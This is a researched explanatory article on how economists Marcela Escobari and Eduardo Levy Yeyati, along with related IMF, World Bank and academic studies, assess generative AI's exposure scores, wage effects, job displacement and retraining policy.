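# Marcela Escobari and Eduardo Levy Yeyati on generative AI, occupations and wages

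## The two authors and the idea of AI exposure

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or sound on request, so it can do some of the work people are paid for. To study its effect on jobs and wages, economists usually begin by breaking each occupation into tasks and asking how many the software could do or help with. They call the result the occupation's exposure to AI. Marcela Escobari and Eduardo Levy Yeyati came to this subject after studying how people in badly paid jobs get into better ones. Both have worked on that question at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington, and each has led its Workforce of the Future initiative, at different times.

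### Escobari and the maps of job moves

Escobari ran Harvard's Center for International Development until 2016, joined Brookings in 2018 and launched the *Workforce of the Future initiative* there. According to Brookings, the initiative studies the loss of middle-class jobs in the United States to globalization and automation, and what local governments can do about it. It produced three long reports under her leadership.

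*Growing Cities that Work for All* (Escobari, Seyal and colleagues, 2019), the earliest of these works, is more about places than people. It maps industries across American metropolitan areas. One map places industries close together if they tend to appear in the same cities, and another if they hire a similar mix of workers. A city that already has the industries closest to a given one probably has most of what that industry needs, so the maps suggest which industries a city could realistically attract. Automation is mostly background, but Escobari and her colleagues already thought of it in terms of tasks. Some jobs were becoming redundant, and many more were changing in the tasks they involved. They also thought that the jobs automating fastest were mainly low-wage ones, a view based on robots and office software, before generative AI.

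In the next report, *Realism About Reskilling*, Escobari, Seyal and Meaney (2019) turned to records of individual workers. They took job changes between 2003 and 2019 from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, and matched each occupation to its typical wage. They calculated the average wage people moved to from each starting wage, then checked whether people leaving a particular occupation did better or worse than that. Telemarketers did much better, while cooks and cleaners had few routes to higher-paid work. Overall, 52 percent of people who switched out of one of the lowest-paid occupations ($10 to $15 an hour) moved to another in the same pay bracket.

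Escobari, Seyal and Daboín Contreras (2021), in *Moving Up*, refined the method and applied it to 228,000 moves among 428 occupations. They counted a move as upward only if the wage gain at least matched the average gain from the same starting wage, because low-paid workers have more room to rise and measuring raises alone would make the worst-paid jobs look better than they are. Retail salespeople and personal care aides, for example, both had a median wage of $12 an hour. People leaving $12 occupations gained $3 on average, so a move from either job counted as upward only if the new one paid at least $15. That was true of 65 percent of moves by retail salespeople and 33 percent of moves by personal care aides. The salespeople often became supervisors or sales representatives, while many of the aides went on to clean houses or look after children for about the same pay.

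The linked survey records do not include wages before and after a move, so "upward" means a move into a better-paid occupation, not an observed raise. Escobari and Levy Yeyati also left out everyone who had a spell of unemployment between jobs, because they wanted to study moves that people chose. They cite an estimate that workers who lose a job involuntarily earn 13 percent less in the next one. The maps are therefore a better guide to where people go by choice than to where they go when their job disappears, and workers whose jobs disappear are the ones most people worry about with AI.

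Another of the report's claims explains why Escobari and colleagues cared so much about occupations. Education, gender, race, tenure, experience and hours together accounted for only about a third of the differences in upward mobility. They wrote that the rest was "likely" due to the occupations themselves, including what people learn in them and how well it carries over to other work. However, they inferred this from the differences left unexplained, which could also reflect many other factors.

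Escobari later returned to government, first at the US Agency for International Development and then at the White House, where she worked on Latin America and migration. Back at Brookings, she connected that work to the old question in *A migration policy in the national interest*, arguing that migrants can complement local workers and help them move up, though not automatically. Brookings still listed her as a senior fellow in April 2026. By July she was vice president and director of its Global Economy and Development program, according to her Brookings profile, *Marcela Escobari*.

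### Levy Yeyati's route to the same subject

Levy Yeyati is a professor of economics and public policy at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Argentina. He was chief economist of the country's central bank in 2002 and has written a good deal on emerging-market finance. His work on labor markets overlaps with Escobari's. In 2020 he and Martín Montané published their own map of occupations based on job-to-job moves, and he later reviewed the methods of *Moving Up*.

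Escobari and Levy Yeyati (2020) argued in *Dislocation of labor markets*, a November 2020 essay, that the pandemic hit Latin American workers harder than American ones partly because of the jobs they held. They applied the percentage fall in employment in each US occupation to the mix of occupations in Argentina and Mexico. With either country's mix, the United States would have lost about 3 million more jobs. The essay is too early to deal with generative AI, but its calculation is very close to that of AI exposure, since both multiply the weight of each part of the whole by the size of the shock to that part. The initiative's publication list, which runs to August 2026, includes nothing by both of them, so a claim one makes about generative AI should not be taken as the other's view.

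Levy Yeyati and Judzik (2024) wrote a book in Spanish, *Automatizados* ("Automated"), about life and work in a time of artificial intelligence, including what might become of free time. The Argentine newspaper La Voz de San Justo headlined its interview about the book *El fin del trabajo tal como lo conocemos es posible y probable* ("The end of work as we know it is possible and probable").

Sources differ on Levy Yeyati's position at Brookings. In *Opening paths to good jobs*, he spoke as a returning senior fellow who now led Workforce of the Future, and Georgetown Americas Institute's *AI and the Future of Work in Latin America* (2025) still lists him as a senior fellow in May 2025. By August 2025, a Brookings author page called him a former nonresident senior fellow. In July 2026, his Brookings profile listed him as a current nonresident senior fellow but did not mention the initiative.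 The initiative's own page names Escobari as its leader under her old title, so it is apparently out of date. The safest reading is that he is a nonresident senior fellow who has led the initiative, and that it is unclear who leads it now.

In the interview about his return, Levy Yeyati said that training should build skills that complement AI rather than compete with it. Few occupations only complement AI or only compete with it, so understanding his advice requires looking at the tasks within a job.

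### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In the task view of work, an occupation is a bundle of tasks that usually fall to the same worker under one job title. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), describes the standard model, in which a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. The tasks cannot substitute for one another. A carmaker can't make up for missing brakes by doing more welding, for example. So when a machine takes over one task, the others still need to be done.

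Substitution means that AI (or any machine) does a task in place of a worker, as a self-checkout till does in place of a cashier. Complementarity means the technology makes the worker's remaining contribution more valuable. The review's example is a pilot with an autopilot. Technology also creates new tasks, and sometimes whole occupations, such as drone pilot or app developer.

Replacing workers with a machine in one task can reduce or increase total employment. The firm needs fewer people for that task, but if its costs fall far enough, it can cut prices, sell more, and need more people for everything else. The bad case is what Daron Acemoglu and his coauthors call "so-so automation", in which the machine is only slightly better than the worker. The firm still switches and the worker loses the task, but the savings are too small to create much demand elsewhere. Levy Yeyati warns of a similar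 "Turing trap", the temptation to cut costs with inferior technology that does not raise productivity.

How AI affects pay in a job depends on which tasks AI takes over, an argument Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues take from the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. If AI does the easy parts of a job, the remaining work demands more expertise, fewer people qualify, and the wage tends to rise. If AI does the parts that used to take years to learn, many more people can do the job, and the wage tends to fall even though the job survives.

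There is also the question of how much of a country's income goes to workers at all. The labor share is the part of national income paid to workers and not to owners of capital. A common version of the older growth models fixes it by assumption. Output in that version is

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha},$$

where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labor, $A$ is the level of technology and $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the wage equals what one more unit of labor adds to output, it comes to $(1-\alpha)Y/L$. Multiply by $L$ and total pay is $(1-\alpha)Y$. Labor's share is therefore $1-\alpha$, whatever happens to $A$. This is awkward, because the labor share has fallen across advanced economies since the 1980s. The task model has no such problem: when tasks pass from workers to machines, the income from those tasks can pass to whoever owns the machines.

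The labor share can fall while pay rises. If output grows from 100 to 130 and total pay from 60 to 70, workers as a group earn more, but their share drops from 60 percent to 54. The labor share can also fall while pay gaps between workers narrow. Levy Yeyati expects this combination from AI and calls it a "Robin Hood effect".

### How an exposure score works

Most exposure scores are weighted averages. Each task gets a score for how far AI could do it or help with it, and a weight for how much it matters in the occupation. For occupation $j$ with tasks $t$,

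$$E_j = \sum_t w_{jt}\, s_t, \qquad \sum_t w_{jt} = 1,$$

where $w_{jt}$ is the weight and $s_t$ the AI score, here between 0 and 1. American studies usually take tasks and weights from O\*NET, a Labor Department database that rates how important each task is in each occupation. The scores come from various places. Some researchers ask AI experts, some ask ordinary workers, some compare task descriptions with the text of patents, and lately many just ask a language model.

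Take an invented job, a claims clerk at an insurance company, with three tasks and made-up numbers.

| Task | Weight | AI score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters to customers | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Checking documents against the policy | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Calming upset callers | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| **Exposure of the occupation** | | | **0.60** |

The international classification of occupations does not include task weights, so researchers who work from it have counted every task equally. Equal weights would lower this clerk's exposure to 0.50 without any change in the job or the technology.

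Suppose clerks like this one work in two different offices, and the weights are also shares of their working time. A claim that takes 100 minutes then needs 50 for letters, 30 for checking and 20 for calls. Both offices buy the same AI system, which cuts the letters to 20 minutes and the checking to 10. A claim now takes 50 minutes, so each clerk can handle twice as many.

The first office has ten clerks and a fixed number of claims, so it needs only five of them and the other five lose their jobs. The second office also has ten clerks, but it passes the savings on in lower prices, its business doubles, and it keeps all ten. They now spend 40 percent of their time on callers, up from 20, and their pay may rise if few people do that part of the job well. If document checking was the hard-won skill, the office can now hire people without it, and pay may go down. The exposure score is 0.60 in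 every one of these cases because the formula doesn't include prices, demand or the scarcity of a skill.

Exposure alone therefore doesn't show whether workers gain or lose. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no accepted meaning for a high score in the research they reviewed, although some authors call their scores a "risk of automation". A high score might mean that the occupation disappears, that it changes, or that its workers need retraining. The score also leaves out whether employers will adopt the technology and what it would cost them. It omits new tasks too, because it sums only over the tasks that the occupation has today.

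The formula also scores each occupation separately, but Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that an occupation may be more exposed than its own score suggests if it has close ties to others that AI affects heavily. *Moving Up* has an example from before generative AI. Escobari and colleagues found that assemblers and machine operators, 4.3 million people in 26 occupations, mostly moved among those same 26 when they changed jobs. Official projections had 21 of the 26 shrinking, so a machine operator who lost a job would have fewer openings in most of the occupations these workers usually move to.

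## How they say generative AI changes jobs and pay

Escobari and Levy Yeyati have written about generative AI separately, and most of the theory is Levy Yeyati's. He outlined it in the interview about his return to Brookings and has since turned parts of it into formal models. Escobari has written mainly about how workers should respond, especially which training is worth paying for.

### Documented knowledge and know-how

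Levy Yeyati argues that generative AI makes good use of recorded knowledge because it trains on numbers, images and language. He thinks it does much worse with experiential knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice. If he is right, that know-how becomes more valuable as AI handles the rest, and education should focus more on it.

Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, give some examples of this know-how. A caseworker learns which clients need closer follow-up, and a negotiator learns to read a room. In their model, a worker's output depends on two inputs:

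$$Y = Q \, F(E + M,\; T)$$

$E$ is the worker's codified knowledge, the kind that schools can teach, and $M$ is the codified knowledge that AI supplies. $T$ is the worker's practical knowledge, and $Q$ covers demand and general productivity. AI adds to codified knowledge but not to practical knowledge.

Suppose one worker has 10 units of codified knowledge and another has 5. Without AI, the first has twice as much. If AI gives each of them another 10, they have 20 and 15, and the first has only a third more. In the model, an extra year of school then raises pay by a smaller percentage than before, even if both workers earn more with AI.

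In the model, AI can make an extra year of experience more valuable for junior workers and less valuable for senior ones. If judgment gained from experience complements knowledge that can be looked up, a caseworker who can look up any rule in seconds gets more out of good judgment about clients. This effect should be largest early in a career, when people learn fastest from practice. But some experience is just familiarity with the old way of doing the job, and AI can make it obsolete.

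All of this assumes that AI supplies the codified knowledge and workers supply the rest. Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge that in other recent models, including one by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, AI supplies the knowledge that depends on context. Workers' knowledge can also become codified. When a company records its sales calls, for example, it turns some of its salespeople's know-how into data that AI can learn from.

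### A test on American wages

Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested the model with wage reports from the Current Population Survey between 2018 and June 2026. Using an exposure ranking that predates ChatGPT, they compared workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, such as software developers and lawyers, with workers in the least exposed quarter, such as truck drivers and waiters. For each group, they estimated how much an extra year of schooling or experience added to hourly pay before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They subtracted the change in the least exposed group from the change in the most exposed group, which removes anything that affected both equally.

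Before the release, an extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5 percent higher pay in the exposed occupations. Afterwards the figure was about 6.9 percent, while in the least exposed occupations it stayed at 1.7 percent. The value of an extra year of experience rose by 0.26 percentage points for people three years into their careers and fell by 0.12 points for people 25 years in. The change went from positive to negative at about 18 years, although more flexible versions of the calculation don't locate that point precisely.

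Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe the change as favoring less experienced workers. An extra year of experience does add more to these workers' pay than before, but their pay did not improve relative to everyone else's. Added up over the first 18 years of experience, the estimated changes widened the pay gap between a newcomer and a colleague with 18 years' experience by nearly 3 percent. Pay gaps due to schooling, by contrast, narrowed.

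The timing supports an AI explanation because the returns to schooling and early experience had no break before the release, and a placebo test at the start of the pandemic showed no effect. But the survey doesn't record who used AI, and it measures experience only as the years since a person probably left school. If employers in exposed occupations kept only their strongest junior staff, the early-career result could be partly due to that selection.

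The schooling result also depends on how one treats the best-paid workers. The survey caps very high earnings, and the Census Bureau changed its method for doing so in 2023. The cap affects 11.5 percent of observations in the exposed occupations and only 0.7 percent in the least exposed. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat a capped wage as "at least this much", and get nearly the same result when they apply one cap to the whole period. When they treat the bureau's new replacement figures as actual wages, the schooling effect moves toward zero in the later years, but the experience result does not change. They also cite a working paper by Absawy that used the same survey and found a rising education premium. The experience finding therefore looks more robust than the schooling finding, although the latter matters more for Levy Yeyati's best-known claim about AI.

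### The Robin Hood effect

Economists used to expect automation to widen pay gaps. In *Why AI May Be Better for Latin America Than You Think*, Levy Yeyati describes the old consensus that machines would replace medium-skilled workers, who would then compete for low-skilled jobs and push down wages there. Generative AI competes with workers in more sophisticated tasks, and he says this is why the World Bank in 2016 and the International Monetary Fund in 2024 reached opposite conclusions about which countries were most at risk. He therefore expects the Robin Hood effect, in which the most qualified workers lose ground to the less qualified, but calls it a "mixed blessing" because labor's share of income would also fall.

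Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero estimate that in the United States, a worker in an exposed occupation with 16 years of schooling and 15 of experience earned about 3 percent less than if pay had followed the pattern in the least exposed occupations. By the same equation, a worker in that occupation with 12 years of schooling lost about 1 percent. The pay gap between them narrowed because the better-educated worker lost more.

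A narrower pay gap can come with greater inequality overall. In an invented example, a small firm has one owner and two workers, and AI raises its income from 100 to 120. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is zero when everyone has the same income and rises as incomes move apart.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Senior worker's pay | 40 | 36 |
| Junior worker's pay | 20 | 24 |
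| Owner's income | 40 | 60 |
| **Total income** | **100** | **120** |
| Senior pay divided by junior pay | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Labor share | 60% | 50% |
| Gini, two workers only | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Gini, all three people | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The Gini is the sum of the income gaps between every pair of people, divided by the number of people times their total income. Before AI, the gaps among the three are 20, 0 and 20, so the Gini is 40/300, or 0.13. Afterwards they are 12, 24 and 36, so the Gini rises to 72/360, or 0.20. The workers' incomes are closer together, but the whole gain has gone to the person who already had as much as the better-paid worker.

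The result depends on the size of the two effects. If the owner's income had risen only to 45, the labor share would still have fallen, to 57 percent, but the overall Gini would have stayed at 0.13. Any smaller rise would have reduced inequality. The result also depends on who owns the firm. If the two workers each owned half of it, their total incomes would go from 60 and 40 to 66 and 54, and inequality would fall by half.

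Levy Yeyati does not quantify either effect in the interview, so it is unclear from his argument whether overall inequality would rise or fall. He forecasts that AI will prolong the documented decline in the labor share.

### Fewer jobs, and the Turing trap

Levy Yeyati also predicts fewer jobs, by which he means less demand for paid hours. He thinks the remaining jobs could be more productive and better paid if education and training adapt. He calls what companies have done with AI so far "barely a preview" because they still treat it as an accessory and have not yet reorganized production around it. He expects this reorganization to take longer than technologists predict. These are judgments, and he doesn't estimate how many jobs would be lost or when.

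He was more cautious with El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper. He declined to say that particular jobs will disappear and suggested that their tasks will probably change. The two statements are compatible, since every occupation could survive with fewer paid hours.

The Turing trap is one way to end up with fewer jobs but not better ones. Taxes can let a firm save money by replacing workers with technology that isn't more productive. Suppose a worker earns $1.70 for answering a customer's question, and payroll taxes bring the employer's cost to $2.00. A chatbot answers it equally well for $1.85. The firm saves 15 cents by switching, but the economy now uses $1.85 of resources for something that took $1.70 of labor. Customers get no more answers than before, and the worker has to find something else to do.

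In *Burning the Bridge*, Levy Yeyati (2026) argues that even a much better technology can leave a country poorer. He models a small economy whose firms replace local workers with foreign AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks. The model gives each task a fixed share of a firm's revenue. If labor gets 60 percent of the revenue and agents take over a quarter of the tasks, labor's share falls to 45 percent and the other 15 percent goes to the foreign supplier. The owners still get their 40 percent. That leaves 85 percent of the revenue in the country, and workers get 53 percent of that amount, down from 60 percent.

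Workers who lose tasks to agents can at first move into jobs that AI can't do, such as personal care. This may lower wages unless national income grows enough to support them. Once wages reach the lowest level people will accept, replacing more workers reduces paid hours. In the model, using more foreign agents in local services then always lowers national income if the agents' costs stay the same, even though output per paid hour rises. For example, an accounting firm with only local customers now sends abroad part of what it used to pay its staff. Exporters are more likely to gain, because agents can help them expand and earn the foreign currency to pay for the agents.

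Much depends on who keeps the savings from using AI agents. If a person does a task for $10 and an agent costs its supplier $2 to do it, there is $8 to divide, and a supplier that keeps 15 percent of that charges $3.20. Using Brazil's national accounts as a reference, Levy Yeyati calculates that if suppliers keep more than about 15 percent of the savings, further adoption in local services reduces the country's value added at constant prices (what it produces minus what it spends on foreign agents), however cheap the agents are to run. For exporters, the threshold is about 66 percent. Consumers may still gain in some cases, because cheaper agents can lower the price of local services by more than incomes fall.

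The gap between 15 and 66 percent is a good reason to treat exporters and local services separately, but neither number is a forecast for Brazil. The accounts date from before generative AI, and Levy Yeyati has no data on the tasks agents have replaced, what they cost to supply or how buyers and suppliers split the savings.

### Training that complements AI

Escobari's advice to workers is close to Levy Yeyati's. "Exposure is not a bad thing," she told Emma Ockerman of Yahoo Finance, adding that workers choosing what to learn should look at complementarity. In Brookings' *The credential boom is here, but which ones actually help workers?* (2026), Escobari and Seyal argue that generative AI makes skills obsolete faster, so people need to learn new ones throughout their careers. They don't measure how much faster, and their evidence is about which short courses and certificates go with higher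 pay.

In *The market value of non-degree credentials*, Levy Yeyati, Seyal and Henn (2025) analyzed 37.7 million American resumes from a database of 156.5 million. They used machine learning to sort the many ways people describe their credentials, and counted a credential as relevant to a job if it was unusually common in that occupation, like a JavaScript certification among software developers. They thank Escobari for her comments on the study.

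A worker's first relevant credential was associated with 3.8 percent higher pay, compared with 1.8 percent for an irrelevant one. Each additional relevant credential was associated with another 1 percent, while additional irrelevant ones showed no increase or slightly lower pay. The premium for a first relevant credential was largest for people without a bachelor's degree, at 6.8 percent. Early-career workers also gained from additional relevant credentials, but experienced workers gained almost nothing from them.

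People choose which credentials to put on a resume, and those who earn them may differ from those who don't in ways the study can't control for. It is therefore uncertain how much of the higher pay comes from the credentials. A larger problem for the AI argument is that a credential can be relevant to a job without complementing AI. A credential would count as highly relevant if it were common among people whose tasks AI is about to take over. The resumes suggest that workers should choose training that fits an occupation, but they don't show which occupations or skills will remain in demand.

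Short courses are also somewhat at odds with the experiential-knowledge argument. If the valuable skills are the ones people learn by practice, a certificate may be a poor way to get them. Levy Yeyati and colleagues themselves warn that relying too much on credentials could shift the burden of training away from employers and neglect skills that people learn better at work.

The speed of AI adoption also matters because retraining takes time. In *Too Fast to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) models an economy with a limited number of retraining places. Suppose AI displaces 1,000 workers and there are places for 100 a year. If the job losses are spread over ten years, everyone can get a place as they lose their job. If they all happen within two years, 800 workers are still waiting at the end of the second year. In the model, some of those who wait become discouraged and leave the labor force for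 good, so faster adoption does permanent harm even though AI displaces no more people in total.

In this model, firms adopt AI too quickly because they ignore how adoption lengthens the queue, causes permanent exits and lowers the wages of people already in nonroutine jobs. However, Levy Yeyati finds that a country with more retraining capacity can benefit from faster adoption. The model's results depend on its assumption that retraining works. The resume study gives some reason to doubt that for older workers, since extra credentials helped them so little.

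### Records of skills and work

Know-how is also hard to prove to a new employer. Levy Yeyati proposes using learning and employment records, which are portable, verified accounts of a person's skills and jobs. He argues that they would reduce the information gap between workers and employers and that AI could make them more useful. For example, a care aide who has become good at managing difficult patients could show an employer a record of that skill as well as a job title.

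Levy Yeyati, Camisassa and Seyal (2025) cover the administrative side of this in *What works for employment records*. They define employment records as structured data on who did what, for whom, where, for how long and with what outcomes. They compare the real-time, worker-centered systems that other countries have already built to see what the United States could learn. They would develop the wage records that American states keep for unemployment insurance into a public system that serves workers as well as administrators.

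Escobari and Seyal want better records mainly to judge training programs. The federal government is extending Pell Grants, which help students pay for education, to courses as short as eight weeks. To qualify, a program must place at least 70 percent of graduates in jobs within 180 days, and graduates' earnings must exceed tuition and fees within a year. Escobari and Seyal want states to go further by linking credential records to employment data and publishing the wages and occupations of people who complete each program. They would also require publicly funded providers to disclose what they teach, how they test it and what it costs. North Carolina already limits some state scholarships to credentials that lead to jobs in growing fields with family-sustaining pay.

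These proposals would be useful with or without AI, and they could help fill the gap left by the resume study. If states knew which jobs people got after each course, they could see whether a credential was losing value as AI took over some of the work. This may be hardest to do in developing countries with many informal workers, where Levy Yeyati hopes records will help most. Informal jobs usually leave no payroll or insurance record, so someone would have to verify that experience another way.

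## Which jobs are exposed: their view and other estimates

Levy Yeyati says generative AI reversed the forecasts of which countries automation threatens most. In 2016 the World Bank thought developing countries were the most exposed to substitution, while in 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) concluded the opposite. Generative AI explains part of the reversal, but the two institutions also measured different things.

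### Why the forecasts reversed

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* estimated that two-thirds of jobs in developing countries could technically be automated, compared with 50 to 60 percent in the United States and Europe. The developing-country figure comes from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimates of how likely computers were to take over each occupation. These estimates covered automation in general, and the World Bank expected routine work to be automated first. Poorer countries had more routine work because richer ones had already lost many routine jobs.

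But the two-thirds figure describes only what was technically possible. Firms in poorer countries adopt technology slowly, and low wages make machines a worse investment. The World Bank therefore expected larger disruption in advanced economies in the near term. Levy Yeyati leaves this out of his summary, so he makes the two forecasts seem more opposed than they are.

*Gen-AI*, by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues at the IMF (2024), used an index that covers only AI. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built it in 2021 by rating how closely ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, relate to 52 human abilities. They weighted the abilities by how much each occupation needs them. Office work scores high on such an index and farm work scores low, so rich countries come out as more exposed. The original index predates ChatGPT, so generative AI can't be the whole reason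 for the reversal. Separating AI from other kinds of automation also contributes to it.

World Bank researchers have since found the same ordering as the IMF. In their analysis of 25 countries, AI was less likely to affect jobs in the low-income ones (*AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*).

### Exposed but shielded

The Felten index doesn't distinguish between AI helping workers and replacing them, so Cazzaniga and colleagues combined it with a rating of complementarity. Melina explained the method at a Brookings seminar (*AI, Work, Macroeconomic Impacts, and Distribution*). The rating uses O\*NET data on communication, responsibility, physical conditions, the consequences of mistakes, how routine the work is, and how much education and training it requires. Judges and clerical workers are both highly exposed, but laws and social norms would keep a judge in charge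 of the ruling, while a clerk has little protection of that kind.

These were the IMF's estimates in 2024, as shares of all workers. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Country group | Exposed, high complementarity | Exposed, low complementarity | Low complementarity as a share of exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 55% |
| Emerging markets | 16% | 24% | 60% |
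| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 69% |

About 60 percent of workers in advanced economies were in highly exposed occupations, and the IMF thought roughly half of those workers were at risk of harm. An occupation counts as highly exposed if its exposure is above the median, so the 60 percent is not the share of work that AI can do. Poorer countries had fewer exposed workers, but a larger proportion of them were at risk. The World Bank's old concern about substitution therefore still applies, but more narrowly.

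Escobari's advice to look at complementarity fits the IMF's approach well. Levy Yeyati's argument fits it less well, because the IMF treats a job's education requirements as protection in its rating, while he thinks AI supplies the kind of knowledge that schools teach. Melina reports that potential complementarity rises with income. In the IMF's simulations, high complementarity also raises wage inequality, the reverse of the Robin Hood effect.

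The rating is a judgment about where society will want a human in charge, not an observation that AI has made anyone's work more valuable. Deciding between Levy Yeyati and the IMF would require knowing which tasks lawyers and clerks actually hand over to AI, and how their hours and pay then change.

### Customer service on four indices

The choice of index can completely change an occupation's position. In *The Potential Distributive Impact of AI-driven Labor Changes in Latin America*, Ciaschi, Falcone and colleagues (2025) at CEDLAS, a research center at Argentina's Universidad Nacional de La Plata, compared four indices, including the Felten index (AIOE) and a version that lowers each score according to the occupation's complementarity with AI (C-AIOE).

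For the GBB index, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond had GPT-4 rate how feasible it would be to automate each of 3,123 tasks. Ciaschi and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on displacement. Benítez-Rueda and Parrado's GENOE index comes closer to forecasting replacement. They had language models answer simulated expert surveys on how likely AI is to replace workers, taking account of regulation, ethics and public acceptance.

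Customer service representatives answer customers' questions and handle complaints. The international classification puts them among customer services clerks, along with bank tellers and receptionists. The four indices use different scales, so only comparisons within a row make sense.

| Index | Customer services clerks | Chief executives and senior officials | Plant and machine operators | Average of 40 groups |
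|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOE | 6.44 | 6.46 | 5.60 | 5.99 |
| C-AIOE | 5.29 | 4.08 | 4.60 | 4.49 |
| GBB | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| GENOE | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

On the Felten index, customer services clerks and chief executives are almost equally exposed. The complementarity adjustment lowers the clerks' score by 18 percent and the executives' by 37 percent. After the adjustment, the clerks rank second highest of the 40 groups and the executives rank near the bottom.

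Customer services clerks rank in the top seven on all four indices, so their high exposure doesn't depend on which of them is used. Machine operators are as replaceable as the clerks according to GENOE but score well below average on GBB. Across occupations, the correlation between GENOE and the Felten index is only 0.03, so an occupation's score on one is almost no help in predicting its score on the other.

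Levy Yeyati would probably accept that AI can do much of a representative's work, because so much of it is looking up and explaining documented information. His argument about know-how applies to the rest, such as calming an angry caller. The complementarity rating rises with face-to-face communication and public speaking, so having learned to calm callers by phone adds little to it.

### Do rich-country scores work elsewhere?

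Ciaschi and colleagues applied the four indices to household surveys from 14 Latin American countries. An occupation gets the same score in every country, so differences between countries' scores come only from their mix of jobs. Argentina ranks first or second on all four indices, but Chile drops from first on the Felten index to eleventh on GENOE, while El Salvador rises from eleventh to second.

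The indices also differ on which workers are at risk. On the Felten and GBB indices, highly skilled workers are more exposed. On the other two, which are designed to exclude work that AI would only assist, the pattern flattens or even reverses at the top of the education and income distribution. The claim that AI competes with the most qualified workers is therefore better supported if it means that AI's abilities overlap with theirs than if it means that AI will replace them.

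Even the basic job counts are uncertain. Customer services clerks make up 5.2 percent of workers in the Dominican Republic but 0.3 percent in Argentina, while general and keyboard clerks make up 1.7 percent in the Dominican Republic and 7.7 percent in Argentina. The two economies differ, but some of the gap probably comes from how each survey codes office jobs.

Another problem is that the same job may involve different tasks or equipment in another country. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) tried to account for differences in equipment, infrastructure and institutions by having a language model assess 18,797 O\*NET tasks separately for each of 124 economies. The model judged whether current technology could feasibly take over a meaningful share of each task's labor, and whether this would replace workers, assist them, or both.

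American exposure scores are a poor guide to how much work is exposed in a poor country. In low-income countries, 43 percent of tasks count as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 7 percent in high-income countries. The scores are a somewhat better guide to which jobs are the most exposed, although the median correlation between local and American rankings of occupations falls from 0.95 in high-income countries to 0.76 in low-income ones.

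Garg and colleagues include robots and ordinary software, as the World Bank's estimate did, but still find more exposure in richer countries. The share of exposed tasks ranges from 3 percent in South Sudan to 62 percent in China. Their results support the IMF's ordering and the World Bank's caution about wages and slow adoption.

Their results give less support to Levy Yeyati's hope that AI will benefit relatively unskilled workers and help developing countries leapfrog in productivity. In every country, tasks where technology would only replace workers outnumber those where it would only assist them, and the imbalance among exposed tasks is generally greater in poorer countries. Even in those countries, clerical jobs are exposed, mostly to replacement. However, roughly half of exposed tasks are labeled "both", so the effect on workers depends a lot on what employers choose to do.

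Garg and colleagues also found some support for the experiential-knowledge argument. Tasks that depend on local knowledge and trusted relationships were less likely to be automatable. But this finding comes from analyzing the language model's explanations for its own labels, so it is weak evidence about real workplaces. They also checked their scores against surveys of firms, and country-specific scores predicted the sophistication of firms' technology better than fixed ones in 11 of 12 countries. This tests where firms use technology, not whether it replaced workers. To test the replacement labels, researchers would need to record the hours people spend on each task before and after their employers adopt AI.

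Two other estimates suggest that the immediate danger in Latin America is limited. According to eTrade for all's *Generative AI could transform millions of jobs in Latin America*, the International Labour Organization and the World Bank found that generative AI could influence 26 to 38 percent of jobs in the region but could fully automate only 2 to 5 percent. They expected productivity gains in 8 to 14 percent. Ciaschi and colleagues simulated AI that only displaces workers, with no policies to reduce the harm, and found moderate increases in poverty and inequality. Both results are consistent with Levy Yeyati's view that tasks will change more often than jobs will disappear.

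### What workers actually use AI for

Exposure scores predict the use of generative AI only loosely. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed American workers four times between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they regularly did and which they had used generative AI for. Depending on the index, exposure scores explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in use across occupations. In most occupations, fewer than half of workers used generative AI at all.

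Clerical and administrative workers, a group that includes customer service representatives in the American classification, used AI less than their scores predicted. Bick and colleagues suggest that limited technical skills and rules on privacy and compliance may hold them back. Jobs where workers used AI more than predicted tended to give them a lot of autonomy.

The gap in customer service may have another cause. If a company has a chatbot answer the easy questions, its representatives may never use AI themselves, even though it has taken over part of their work. A survey of workers would miss this, so it is better at detecting where AI helps workers than where it replaces them. Low reported use therefore doesn't mean that a representative's job is safe.

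In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues analyzed conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and separated the user's goal from what the AI did. For example, a representative who asks how to process a refund gets help with the task, but one who asks for a finished reply to the customer has the AI do the writing. Administrative support, sales and computer work scored high, and the results had a correlation of 0.73 with an earlier exposure score.

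However, Bick and colleagues point out that the software sorting these conversations usually doesn't know the user's occupation. It classifies more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4 percent of workers. When they compared their survey with logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 across tasks.

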